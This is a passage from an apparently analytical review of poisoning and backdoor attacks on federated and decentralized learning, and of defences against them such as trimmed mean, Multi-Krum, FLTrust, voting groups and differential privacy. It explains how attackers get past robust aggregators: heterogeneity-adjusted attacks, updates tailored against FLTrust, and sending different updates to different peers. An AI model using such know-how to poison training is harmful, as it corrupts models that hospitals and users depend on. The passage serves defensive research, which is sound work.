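Leaving out the most distant participants when calculating δ, as in the adaptive rule of He and colleagues, prevents this kind of inflation but can again exclude honest minorities. One of the eight hospitals with the value 0 would leave out the two with the value 1, find no differences among the rest, and set δ to zero. It would then ignore those two hospitals completely. A trial run with trusted participants avoids both problems, because it can supply a threshold that includes honest minorities and that later participants cannot change. The threshold would still need revising during training, since honest updates become shorter.

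### Stating the permitted error

Participants can judge whether the cost is acceptable only if the operator tells them how large an error the rule permits. Published values of κ can mislead here, because they are often only upper limits and different proofs give different values for the same rule. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define a *robustness coefficient*, κ\*, as the smallest κ for which the guarantee holds. Each rule has exactly one for given values of n and f. For 20 participants of whom two are malicious, the known limits are:

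| Rule | κ\* is at least | κ\* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 18 updates | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Krum | 1 | 6.6 |

In the case that gives Multi-Krum its lower limit, two participants send −1, sixteen send 0 and two send 0.99. Multi-Krum discards the two that sent −1, because they are 0.01 further from the sixteen at 0 than the two that sent 0.99, and returns 0.11. The true average is almost zero if everyone is honest, and −0.11 if the two that sent 0.99 are attackers. In both cases, the two discarded participants are honest but have no influence on the result.

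An operator that uses the trimmed mean and has measured an honest variance of 4 could tell participants that the combined update will be within about 1.8 of the honest average in each round, provided at most two of the 20 participants are attackers. This guarantee is looser for a large model, because the variance adds up differences across all the weights. If honest updates vary equally in every direction, the permitted distance grows with the square root of the number of weights, a factor of about 32,000 for a billion weights. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* classifies rules as weak if their error can grow this way, and presents a stronger rule whose error does not.

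The permitted distance also doesn't show how the error is distributed among participants. In the first example, the trimmed mean raises the average loss by only 0.02, but it raises the loss of each hospital with rare patients by 0.18. The operator therefore needs to publish separate results for different groups of patients, measured on data that include the rare ones, and compare them with results from a run that uses plain averaging among trusted participants.

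## How large is the remaining risk in real systems?

An attack that no aggregator can rule out may still be unlikely or do little harm. Under the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, what attackers can always achieve depends heavily on their share of the participants. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of misdiagnosing a certain patient when everyone is honest. If one participant in 20 is malicious, attackers can always raise that chance to about 1.26 per cent. If one in 10,000 is malicious, they can always raise it to only about 1.0005 per cent. These figures are minimums, so estimating the actual risk requires tests that resemble real systems.

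### The case that the risk is small

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that researchers had been studying attackers who could hardly exist in large systems. Leading attack papers assumed an attacker controlled up to 25 per cent of the participants, and defence papers assumed up to 50 per cent. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and had about a billion installations, so 25 per cent would have meant 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that an attacker who breaks into phones and controls their updates could compromise at most about 0.01 per cent of them, while one who only feeds the phones false data could compromise about 0.1 per cent. These limits came from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google,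 so they knew such systems but also had an interest in the answer.

They simulated untargeted attacks on systems of 1,000 to 34,000 participants, with the server choosing 25 or 50 at random each round. Under plain averaging, false data from 0.1 per cent of participants lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent, and false updates from 0.01 per cent lowered it to 82.9 per cent. On shopping records, false updates lowered accuracy from 85.4 to 76.4 per cent. The paper's figures for handwritten characters are inconsistent, with losses between 2 and 10 percentage points. With the same shares of attackers, norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each kept the loss to 1 point or less. Norm bounding did about as well as the other two and needs little more server computation than plain averaging.

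The results for plain averaging are weaker than they look, because they record the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. If 0.01 per cent of participants are malicious and each round includes 50, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that a single huge update from an attacker is enough to ruin the model, so the high accuracy may belong to a model from before the attacker's first appearance. A server that saves earlier models could return to one of them. But the same paper puts the number of participants in real systems at up to 5,000 per round, and at that size an attacker would take part in about 39 per cent of rounds. The argument that the risk is small therefore depends on norm bounding or a similar limit.

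With such a limit, the case holds up well against slow attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of participants sending false updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points. Raynal and Troncoso's attackers did pull the model off course, but they made up 10 per cent of the participants, 100 times the share in Shejwalkar's test.

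### What later tests confirm

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, tested an even larger population, the 342,477 users in a dataset from the programming site Stack Overflow. The server chose 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds, and the attack had no effect even on plain averaging. Each user took part 0.2 times on average, so most never took part. This hampers attackers, but it also rules out defences that rely on a participant's earlier updates, such as the momentum method of Karimireddy and colleagues.

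These results don't cover targeted poisoning, because Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. They note that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite the best defences. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoor attacks on six datasets of images, text and tables. Between 1 and 10 per cent of the 100 participants were malicious, and the server averaged the updates of ten participants per round without any defence. To make the test realistic, the researchers gave participants different data, computing speeds and connections, so that some updates never arrived. They also averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of training, because a backdoor that works in the final round may have failed in the rounds before it.

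When all participants were alike and had reliable connections, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under the realistic conditions, success depended on the dataset. On one set of tabular records, one attack kept working while three others stayed weak. On another, an attack reached a high success rate only where the model's overall accuracy collapsed, which would have exposed the attack. But several attacks often succeeded on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

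Chen, Zhao and colleagues overstate their case when they call a five-round attack almost impossible, with a chance of 0.001 per cent. That is the chance that the server picks one particular participant five times in a row. If 10 of the 100 participants are malicious, at least one of them takes part in 67 per cent of rounds, and the chance that any given five rounds in a row all include a malicious participant is about 13 per cent.

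### How tests flatter defences

*On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how 50 papers had tested their defences. The table gives its main findings, and the last two rows come from the 2025 follow-up.

| Choice made in the test | Share of papers | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions rest mainly on MNIST | 30% | flatters the defence |
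| Honest data are IID | about 50% | flatters the defence |
| Only simple attacks | about 40% | flatters the defence |
| A training method that learns slowly | about 40% | exaggerates the attack |
| No test with a large population of devices | 76% | hides costs and practical obstacles |
| No separate results for each participant | 96% | hides harm to a few participants |

The choice of dataset alone can reverse a conclusion about robustness. Khan and colleagues attacked a trimmed mean with 20 per cent of participants malicious. Accuracy fell only from 98.7 to 96.7 per cent on MNIST, but from 82 to 65 per cent on a larger collection of handwritten characters and from 82 to 50 per cent on CIFAR-10.

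How researchers divide the data among participants also matters. One common method sorts participants into groups and gives everyone in a group similar data. Each honest participant's data then resembles that of many others, so an unusual update is more likely to be poisoned than it would be in a real system. Khan and colleagues recommend giving every participant its own mix of data. The slow training methods in the table have the opposite effect. They give attackers more rounds to do harm, which makes an elaborate defence look more necessary than it is.

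Attacks can also be too weak for the data. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, took two older attacks designed for IID data and adjusted them to the wider spread of honest updates in non-IID data. Across standard datasets and several ways of dividing them, the adjusted attacks often did more damage than attacks designed for heterogeneous data. The earlier example with five participants suggests why. The honest updates 1, 2, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of 1.58, while 2.9, 3, 3 and 3.1 have one of 0.07. An attacker who stays within one standard deviation of the average can move 22 times as far in the first case. A defence that withstands the unadjusted attack may have faced an attacker who moved much less than the spread allowed.

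*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports results for a defence meant to withstand a malicious majority. With 70 per cent of participants malicious, accuracy was 82.7 per cent on IID data and 66.9 per cent on the most heterogeneous data. Heterogeneity also lowered accuracy without an attack, but only from 91.0 to 84.2 per cent. The attack therefore reduced accuracy by about 8 points on IID data and about 17 points, roughly twice as much, on the most heterogeneous data.

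New attacks can also defeat defences that passed every earlier test. Yue and colleagues built one that steers the model to a nearby set of weights with poor performance. It lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 per cent more than other leading attacks, even against a server that switches between several aggregators. Yue and colleagues know of no aggregator that suits every situation. *SoK* notes that researchers often test defences separately against untargeted attacks and backdoors, so success against one is little evidence of success against the other.

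These studies measure what attackers can do once they control a substantial share of the participants, often a fifth or more. Shejwalkar and colleagues ask how large a share attackers could obtain, so the two sets of results are compatible. Which matters more depends on the system.

### Phones, consortia and open training

| | Phones under one company's server | Consortium of hospitals or companies | Open training of language models |
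|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | anyone with the app | organisations that sign a contract | anyone with suitable hardware |
| Participants | thousands to billions | 2 to 100 | no fixed limit |
| Participation | a tiny fraction per round | everyone in every round | depends on the project |
| Differences in data | large | often large | small if all use the same public text |
| Tests of poisoning | large simulations, mostly of untargeted attacks | simulations of false data from patients or customers | none in the studies above |

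The percentage of phones an attacker could realistically control depends on the size of the system. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that each phone would cost an attacker about $25. Controlling 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would therefore require 100,000 phones and cost $2.5 million, before paying any engineers. They argue that anyone with such resources could earn more from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. For an app with 10,000 users, however, 0.01 per cent is a single phone. Khan and colleagues therefore consider Gboard and Apple's Siri less exposed than the many small and medium-sized systems that developers build with public software libraries.

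One malicious member of a 20-hospital consortium takes part in every round and makes up 5 per cent of the participants, 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. They simulated organisations that collect data from many people, some of whom supply false data, and found no effect even under plain averaging. They did not test false updates from an organisation itself, which they consider impractical because an attacker would have to stay inside a professionally run computer system for a long time, or a member would have to break its contract and risk prosecution. These obstacles probably make such attacks rare, but they do not limit the damage if one happens. The diabetes and steering experiments, each with about ten participants, are closer to this setting than to a phone network.

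Open training of a language model over the internet lacks both safeguards. There may be no contract, and one person may join under many names. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator prevents such fake identities, so their percentages do not apply here. Similar data across participants would help the defence, but a small malicious share is less reassuring if the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor barely grows with the size of the training set. The closest test, on Stack Overflow data, used a small next-word predictor and an untargeted attack.

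There is little evidence about the checks used in working systems. The best-known deployments are Gboard and Siri on phones and the credit-risk models of WeBank, a Chinese bank. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that applications of this kind used only plain averaging for aggregation. In 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues listed 14 software platforms for federated learning, of which 11, including FATE, which WeBank introduced, offered no defence against poisoning. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offered Krum or a related rule.

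Readers cannot tell from a list of software features what Google, Apple or WeBank check today, since an operator can add its own tests. For hospitals and drug companies, the most useful missing evidence is a test in which a member organisation sends false updates under realistic conditions. For open training, even the likely share of attackers is unknown. Researchers cannot fill these gaps with public data alone because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, the datasets in real federated systems are proprietary.

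### Why peer-to-peer networks are more exposed

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* that removing the server gives a malicious participant several advantages, including greater influence. If a server limits the length of updates from 100 participants, each has about 1 per cent of the influence on the average. In a peer-to-peer network, a participant with four neighbours averages five models, including its own, so each neighbour has 20 per cent.

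The attacker can also send each neighbour a different update, so it can ruin a chosen participant's model while doing less harm to the rest. Finally, it sees its neighbours' individual updates rather than only a combined model, which makes it easier to cancel them out.

Raynal and colleagues tested these advantages on MNIST with eight honest participants and one attacker. The honest participants held different digits and used self-centred clipping. In one network everyone had four neighbours, and in the other a single participant linked two clusters. The table gives average percentage accuracy after 300 epochs. Participants could calculate the "ideal" threshold only if they knew who was honest.

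| Network and threshold | Baseline | Attack on everyone | Attack on one: the victim | Attack on one: the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours each, fixed | 87.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 49.4 |
| Four neighbours each, ideal | 83.9 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 62.1 |
| Two clusters, fixed | 80.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 35.3 |
| Two clusters, ideal | 62.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.3 |

An accuracy of 9.8 per cent is no better than guessing. The attacker replaced every honest model with its own within 150 epochs, because its direct neighbours passed the damage on to their own neighbours.

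The attacker in these tests knew every message in the network, which Raynal and colleagues consider very unlikely in practice. However, an attacker needs to know only the updates that one victim receives to cancel out what that victim learns. Many peer-to-peer methods let participants choose their neighbours, so an attacker could connect to everyone. One attacker among nine participants is also a large share, so the results are weak evidence about large networks with few attackers.

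More connections reduce each neighbour's influence. When Raynal and colleagues compared networks under plain averaging, a ring, in which everyone has two neighbours, was the most vulnerable and a fully connected network the least. But with 100 participants, full connection takes 9,900 messages per round, compared with 200 through a server.

Even a fully connected network was more vulnerable than a server-based system. In a network of nine, the attacker had the same influence as it would have had through a server, but it could still send everyone a different update. When it sent each participant a slightly noisy copy of that participant's own update, accuracy fell below that of a server-based system in which it sent one noisy average. The broadcast protocol that Gupta and Vaidya mention can prevent this, but it requires even more communication.

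The comparison assumes an honest server. A dishonest server would have more power than any single member of a peer-to-peer network has at the start. This matters even for the phone networks that look safest. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that an attacker able to control a tenth or more of the phones would most plausibly be a company insider, who would probably control the server too.

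## Which designs ease the conflict, and at what price?

A server that sees only updates cannot tell an unusual hospital from an attacker. Some designs therefore give the server more information, such as a small set of clean data or reliable knowledge of who sent each update. Others let false updates through but limit how many models each one can spoil. All of these designs sacrifice some learning, privacy or openness to new participants.

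### Clean data on the server

An operator can collect a small dataset that it trusts, often called a *root dataset*, and judge updates against it. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, give an update u the score

$$L_r(\theta)-L_r(\theta-\gamma u)-\rho\,\|u\|^2 ,$$

where θ is the current model, γ the step size and L_r the loss on a few clean examples. An update scores well if it lowers this loss, and loses points for length at a rate set by ρ. The server averages the n − f̂ updates with the highest scores. It draws the examples only after the updates have arrived, so attackers cannot tailor updates to them. As long as f̂ is at least f, the method needs only one honest participant.

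Xie and colleagues drew four images per round in their experiments. Their argument that one would be enough in theory is doubtful, because ten attackers could each send an update that helps with one class of image and harms the other nine. Whichever class the server's single image belonged to, one of these updates would score very well.

A more serious limitation is that their guarantee for heterogeneous data assumes the server's examples represent everyone's data, as when a coordinator holds the whole training set and sends parts of it to volunteers' computers. Such a server could train the model alone, so collaboration saves it only computing time.

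Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, ask less of the clean data. The server trains the current model on its root dataset to get an update of its own, g₀. Each participant's update gᵢ then receives a trust score sᵢ, the cosine of its angle to g₀, or zero if the angle exceeds 90 degrees. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and calculates

$$g=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\dfrac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

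Attackers gain nothing from sending huge updates or ones that point backwards, but they can still push the model sideways. Suppose that 20 of 100 participants are malicious and all send the same update, at 45 degrees to the server's update g₀. If every honest update points in the same direction as g₀, the attackers hold 15 per cent of the weight and push the model sideways by about a tenth of the length of g₀ per round. But if the server calculates g₀ from only 100 examples, it is noisy, and honest updates may agree with it only loosely. If their average score is 0.2, the attackers hold 47 per cent of the weight and the sideways push grows to a third of the length of g₀.

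The method still worked well in tests. With 100 root images and 20 of 100 participants malicious, Cao and colleagues reached an error rate of 5 per cent on unevenly divided MNIST data, and 6 per cent under an attack designed against FLTrust. Training on the root images alone gave an error rate of 21 per cent. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* reports a larger gap in an IID test in which 60 per cent of participants mislabelled their data. Federated training guided by 100 trusted images reached 89.4 per cent accuracy, whereas training only on those images reached at most 28.7 per cent.

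These results count against Raynal and Troncoso's argument that a server with data good enough to judge updates has little to learn from participants, because both servers had a great deal to learn. The results also fit the earlier finding that testing a model takes far fewer examples than training one.

### Why the root data must be representative

Cao and colleagues also skewed the root dataset by taking progressively more of its 100 images from a single class. The table shows the resulting error rates in per cent, where 90 is no better than guessing.

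| Share of root data from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack on FLTrust | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack on FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 27 | 6 | 8 |
| 60% | 21 | 68 | 8 | 13 |
| 80% | 90 | 90 | 11 | 90 |
| 100% | 90 | 90 | 80 | 90 |

An operator could easily miss the danger in a trial without attackers. At 60 per cent on CIFAR-10, such a trial would show only three percentage points of extra error, but an attack would raise the error rate to 68 per cent.

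The test also understated the risk to honest participants with unusual data. Cao and colleagues sorted participants into ten groups, each with similar data. Khan and colleagues criticised this method because no honest participant is the only one with its kind of data. If only one hospital treats a disease missing from the root data, its update might be nearly at right angles to the server's, and its trust score would then be close to zero. Clean data let a server learn much more about the kinds of cases it already has examples of, but they do not help it judge what participants report about other kinds.

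Cao and colleagues proved a bound on how far the final model can be from the best one, whatever the number of attackers. The bound shrinks with the square root of the size of the root dataset, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that participants' data and root data come from the same distribution and that the loss curves upwards everywhere. Because the bound holds even when every participant is malicious, it cannot reflect anything that honest participants contribute. The only evidence that they contribute a lot comes from the experiments.

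Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to create clean data. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests using data that an institution already owns, or a few samples given with consent and checked by hand. A third party, such as an auditor, can hold the clean data instead of the server, but *FL-OA* (2026) points out that the auditor's data will differ from the data on participants' devices.

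Later methods are designed to handle heterogeneity better. *Bant* (2025) weights updates by how much they lower the loss on the server's data, and its guarantees require participants' data to be similar rather than identically distributed. In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) have intermediate servers each judge a group of similar participants. They report an improvement of more than 50 per cent over FLTrust on CIFAR-10 under two attacks. This design requires someone to know which participants are similar and to find clean data that suits each group. *FedGuard* (2025) describes defences based on trusted data as much less effective when participants' data differ strongly or many participants are malicious.

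### Do combined tests escape the conflict?

Zeno's score is a hybrid because it tests an update's behaviour and penalises its length. Studying Zeno is therefore one way to check whether hybrids face the same conflict as simpler rules, as Raynal and Troncoso expect.

Suppose that a server, like the small hospital in the earlier example, has only children's records, and that neither an honest update nor a poisoned one changes the loss on them. If the honest update has length 1 and the poisoned one 0.5, they score −ρ and −0.25ρ, so the server ranks the poisoned one higher. The length penalty does not make up for the missing data, and here it favours the attacker, who can choose a short update, while the honest hospital must send the update its data produce.

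Combined tests do better where the server's data cover the cases under attack, because each test can stop attacks that another misses. Cao and colleagues showed this by removing parts of FLTrust one at a time. Removing the rescaling of updates let one attack raise the error rate on MNIST from 5 to 94 per cent, and removing the rule that gives backward-pointing updates a score of zero let every untargeted attack raise it to 90 per cent.

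A limit on the length of updates also gives a behaviour test more time to detect an attack. Suppose the limit keeps attackers from raising the error rate by more than half a point per round. A test with a margin of five points would miss the change in any single round. If the server compares the current model with one saved ten or more rounds earlier, it can detect the accumulated damage and restore the saved one. This works against attacks that lower overall accuracy, but not against an error planted on inputs missing from the test data.

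Raynal and Troncoso's expectation is right about detection, since two tests that rely on the same incomplete data can both miss the same attack. Hybrids can still greatly reduce the damage from attacks on well-covered inputs.

### Separate groups and a vote

The server can also divide the participants into groups, have each group train its own model, and let the models vote on every input. An attacker can spoil only its own group's model, so nobody has to detect it. With two possible answers and 20 participants, the vote tolerates these numbers of attackers:

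| Groups | Participants per group | Attackers tolerated if the groups would all agree | If one honest group gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

The guarantee holds for each input separately, so it covers targeted attacks, and it doesn't depend on what the attackers send. It requires the server to keep one person from joining under several names. The last row shows the loss in learning. The vote tolerates nine attackers, but the participants share only their answers, and no participant's model has learned anything from anyone else's data.

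Heterogeneity weakens the vote because the groups must reach the right answer independently. If only two of the 20 hospitals treat a certain disease, at most two of the five groups can learn to recognise it, and the other three may outvote them even without an attack. If three hospitals treat it and the server happens to put them in different groups, the right answer wins three votes to two, and a single attacker can reverse the result.

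If each model can learn from fewer examples, the groups can be smaller and there can be more of them. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture, tested this with Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains models on separate parts of a dataset and has them vote. They changed only the data augmentation, the altered copies of images that help a model learn more from each example. This doubled the method's *certified robustness*, a measure of how much poisoning provably leaves its answers unchanged, on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, without reducing accuracy on either.

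Wang and colleagues divided a single central dataset and counted poisoned examples rather than malicious participants. Their results show that using data better can increase protection, but they don't show that hospitals with different patients would agree often enough for a vote to work. But if hospitals could learn as much in groups of two as they now do in groups of four, a consortium of 20 could tolerate four attackers instead of two.

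### Blending a shared model with a personal one

Participants can join partly, each keeping a personal model that the shared model influences only to a degree. The Ditto method, for example, trains the personal model with a penalty on its distance from the shared one.

A simple calculation shows how much influence the shared model should have. Let v be the expected squared error of the model a participant trains alone, which is large if it has few records. Let w be the squared error of the shared model for this participant's own patients, due to both heterogeneity and attacks. If the participant's own error is random and averages zero, a blend that gives the shared model weight λ has an expected squared error of

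$$(1-\lambda)^2v+\lambda^2w ,$$

which is lowest at λ = v/(v + w). Full collaboration, with λ = 1, is the best choice only if the shared model has no error at all for this participant. With v = 4:

| Squared error of the shared model, w | Best weight λ | Error of the best blend | Error if λ stays at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no attack) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 (mild attack) | 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 36 (severe attack) | 0.1 | 3.6 | 23.2 |

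The best blend is always better than working alone, which gives an error of 4. But a participant that sets λ for conditions without an attack and never changes it can end up far worse off. It needs to keep estimating w, which it can do by comparing blends on its own held-out records. As in Qiao's method, those records are a fair sample of the inputs that matter to this participant. They don't show how well a blend works for patients it has never treated, so for those patients an attack on the shared model also affects the blend.

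A single weight also works poorly when the shared model is right about some things and wrong about others. *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, with synthetic records from 13 medical sites. The minority sites have only 30 training patients each, so they need help from the majority. Their patients follow the majority's pattern in five of six groups of variables, but in the sixth the effect is reversed. An ideal method would use the majority's knowledge only for the five groups that match, but one blending weight for the whole model treats all six alike. The benchmark also adds one, three or five malicious sites. Its designers chose the true probabilities, so they can calculate exactly whether any transfer of knowledge helps.

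### Proof that an update comes from real training

Lycklama and colleagues' cryptographic proofs show only that an update has a small norm. A stronger proof would show, without revealing the data, that a participant fixed its dataset before training began and calculated every update from it correctly. An attacker could still poison its data but could no longer send arbitrary updates.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) helps to estimate how useful such a proof would be. Earlier work had found that similar guarantees for the loss on the training data hold whether attackers send arbitrary updates or poison data. Boudou and colleagues studied *generalisation*, or how well the model does on new data. They measured *stability*, or how much the model's loss on any example can change when a single honest training record is replaced. A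 model that depends heavily on single records may do much worse on new data than on its training data.

For convex losses, if f of n participants are malicious, poisoned data worsen stability by on the order of f/(n − f). Arbitrary updates worsen it by at most on the order of √(f/(n − f)), as long as attackers stay clearly below half. For 2 attackers among 20 participants, these expressions equal 0.11 and 0.33. Boudou and colleagues proved that arbitrary updates are worse, but their proof covers only one aggregator, SMEA, and only cases where at least a third of participants are malicious. With few attackers, the true difference may be smaller than these values suggest.

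Their proof shows that the extra power comes from being able to send updates that could not be calculated from data. SMEA averages the n − f updates that vary least among themselves. Suppose 6 of 18 participants are malicious. Six honest participants send 1, the other six send −1, and all the attackers send 2. SMEA keeps the 1s and the 2s and returns 1.5, although the honest average is 0. If no genuine record can produce an update above 1, an attacker who must calculate its update from data cannot send 2.

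The attackers can also react during training. If one honest record changes, they can notice the small difference in the honest updates and switch to sending a very large value. SMEA then discards their values and returns roughly 0, so changing a single record has moved the result by 1.5. Attackers who had to choose their data in advance could not do this.

Robust aggregation can be unnecessary when attackers only mislabel their data and otherwise follow the protocol. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this case in peer-to-peer networks in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They proved that a plain weighted average can beat robust rules when honest participants' data differ enough and the network has certain weaknesses. One weakness is that attackers make up a larger share of some honest participant's neighbourhood than of the whole network,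 which easily happens where participants have few neighbours. Another is that honest participants are connected to one another only through attackers.

In one example, ten participants each held MNIST images of a different digit, and one reversed its labels, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. The weighted average stayed accurate in both networks tested, but five robust rules were much less accurate in one of them. These rules limit the influence of unusual updates, and each honest participant's updates were unusual because no one else had images of its digit.

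The result covers false labels on genuine inputs. A proof of correct training does not guarantee that the inputs are genuine, because a hospital can train correctly on invented patients. To close that gap, a trusted party, such as the laboratory that ran a test, would have to sign each record when it is created. Even then, heterogeneity would limit what any method can achieve, because a participant with genuine but misleading records looks the same as one with unusual patients.

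### Control over who joins, and accountability afterwards

Checking identities and signing contracts can reduce the number of attackers without testing anyone's data, so this is the only one of these designs that need not penalize honest participants for having unusual data. With 20 participants, lowering the realistic number of attackers from five to one cuts the smallest possible κ from 0.5 to 0.056, which reduces the squared error that attackers can cause ninefold. However, strict entry requirements may keep out small clinics, whose patients may be the ones missing from everyone else's data. They also don't help if someone breaks into a trusted member's computers.

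*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) describes a peer-to-peer system that holds participants accountable for cheating. Each participant signs its updates with a cryptographic key. If it sends different updates to different neighbours in the same round, the two signatures together prove that it cheated. Anyone can check this proof, and all honest participants then permanently exclude that key. This removes one of the main advantages attackers have in peer-to-peer networks.

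All participants then apply Multi-Krum to the same set of updates. Gillespie has them use whole-number arithmetic, because a tiny rounding difference could change which updates Multi-Krum selects and leave participants with different models. His version averages n − f − 2 updates. The prototype has ten participants, three of them malicious, so it keeps five updates and discards at least two of the seven honest ones in every round.

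Signatures cannot prove that an update is poisoned. An attacker who sends everyone the same plausible but harmful update breaks no rule the system can check, and only Multi-Krum limits the damage. Permanent exclusion also allows a thief who steals an honest hospital's key to get that hospital permanently expelled.

### What happens when updates must stay hidden

Many of these designs require someone to examine individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

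| Design | What someone must see | Use with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted reference data | every update | only through a costly joint computation |
| Groups and a vote | one model per group | possible, but each total hides fewer participants |
| Blending | the shared model | possible without changes |
| Proof of length or correct training | the proof | possible, at the cost of producing and checking proofs |
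| Admission control | identities | possible |
| Signed updates open to all | every update | not possible in this form |

Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, show how participants can use a robust rule without revealing their updates to anyone. The participants choose a random committee from among themselves, large enough that most of its members are almost certainly honest. Each participant splits its update into pieces that reveal nothing on their own, sends one piece to each committee member, and proves that the update has a valid form. The committee then jointly calculates the robust result from the pieces.

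This approach works for several rules, including FLTrust and a form of clipping. For another rule, RSA, combining updates from 1,000 participants took about 46 seconds of processor time per round for a model of 100,000 weights. That is manageable, but the model is tiny by current standards. The proofs of valid form also do not show whether the data behind an update are good.

### Privacy noise makes attackers harder to limit

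Even a finished model can reveal something about its training data. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise. *User-level* differential privacy protects a participant's whole contribution by ensuring that replacing their entire dataset can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e to the power ε_p, plus a small allowance δ_p. Smaller values of ε_p and δ_p give stronger protection but require more noise.

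Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved how much accuracy this must cost when attackers are present. For the hardest problems, and leaving out constant factors, the expected squared distance between the final model and the honest optimum is at least

$$\frac{G^2}{\mu^2}\left[\frac fn+\left(1+\frac fn\right)\frac{d\,\ln(1/\delta_p)}{\varepsilon_p^{2}\,(n-f)^2}\right],$$

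where d is the number of weights and G and μ again measure heterogeneity and curvature. The first term in the brackets is the cost of attackers without any privacy noise. The other is the cost of privacy, which attackers increase by the factor 1 + f/n.

For a model with 10,000 weights, ε_p = 0.5, δ_p = 0.00001 and 10 per cent of participants malicious, the attack term is 0.1 however many participants there are. The privacy term is about 0.63 for 1,000 participants and 0.006 for 10,000. A large phone network can therefore use this kind of privacy, and attackers remain its main problem. For a consortium of 20 hospitals, the privacy term is 2,500 times as large as for 1,000 participants, so noise strong enough to hide a whole hospital would probably ruin the model.

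Both terms scale with G², so heterogeneity increases the error from privacy protection as well as the error from attacks. More records per participant don't lower the bound, because in the worst case a participant's records are all copies of one another. Xiang and colleagues also designed a method that achieves a remaining error of the same order as the bound when the loss is strongly convex.

The bound applies whether the server or the participants add the noise. But Xiang and colleagues' method needs a trusted server, which sees the individual updates and adds noise only after combining them. If participants don't trust the server, each must add noise to its own update before sending it. This makes honest updates differ more, so a false update can be further off without standing out. In the earlier example, the honest updates were 2.9, 3, 3 and 3.1, so a false one had to be close to 3 to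 blend in. If each participant added noise with a variance of 2.5, the honest updates would typically be as spread out as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) compares the guarantees of several methods of this kind. In one method, which adds noise locally to protect single records, part of the error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of honest participants, not to its square. Another part depends on the share of attackers and the strength of the privacy protection, and doesn't fall as more participants join.

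Noise also interferes with the other designs. If 1,000 participants split into five groups of 200, the privacy term for each group's model is 25 times as large as for a single shared model. A root dataset avoids some of the noise only if its owners accept having no privacy protection for it. Islamov and colleagues list reliance on such a non-private dataset as a drawback of one earlier method.

Privacy noise offers some protection against attackers if the limit on influence also applies to malicious participants. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of misdiagnosing a certain patient and ε_p is 0.5, two attackers can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 per cent, plus a small amount that depends on δ_p. For ten attackers the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so it gives no protection. Xiang and colleagues' definition covers only honest participants, so meeting it does not guarantee this protection.
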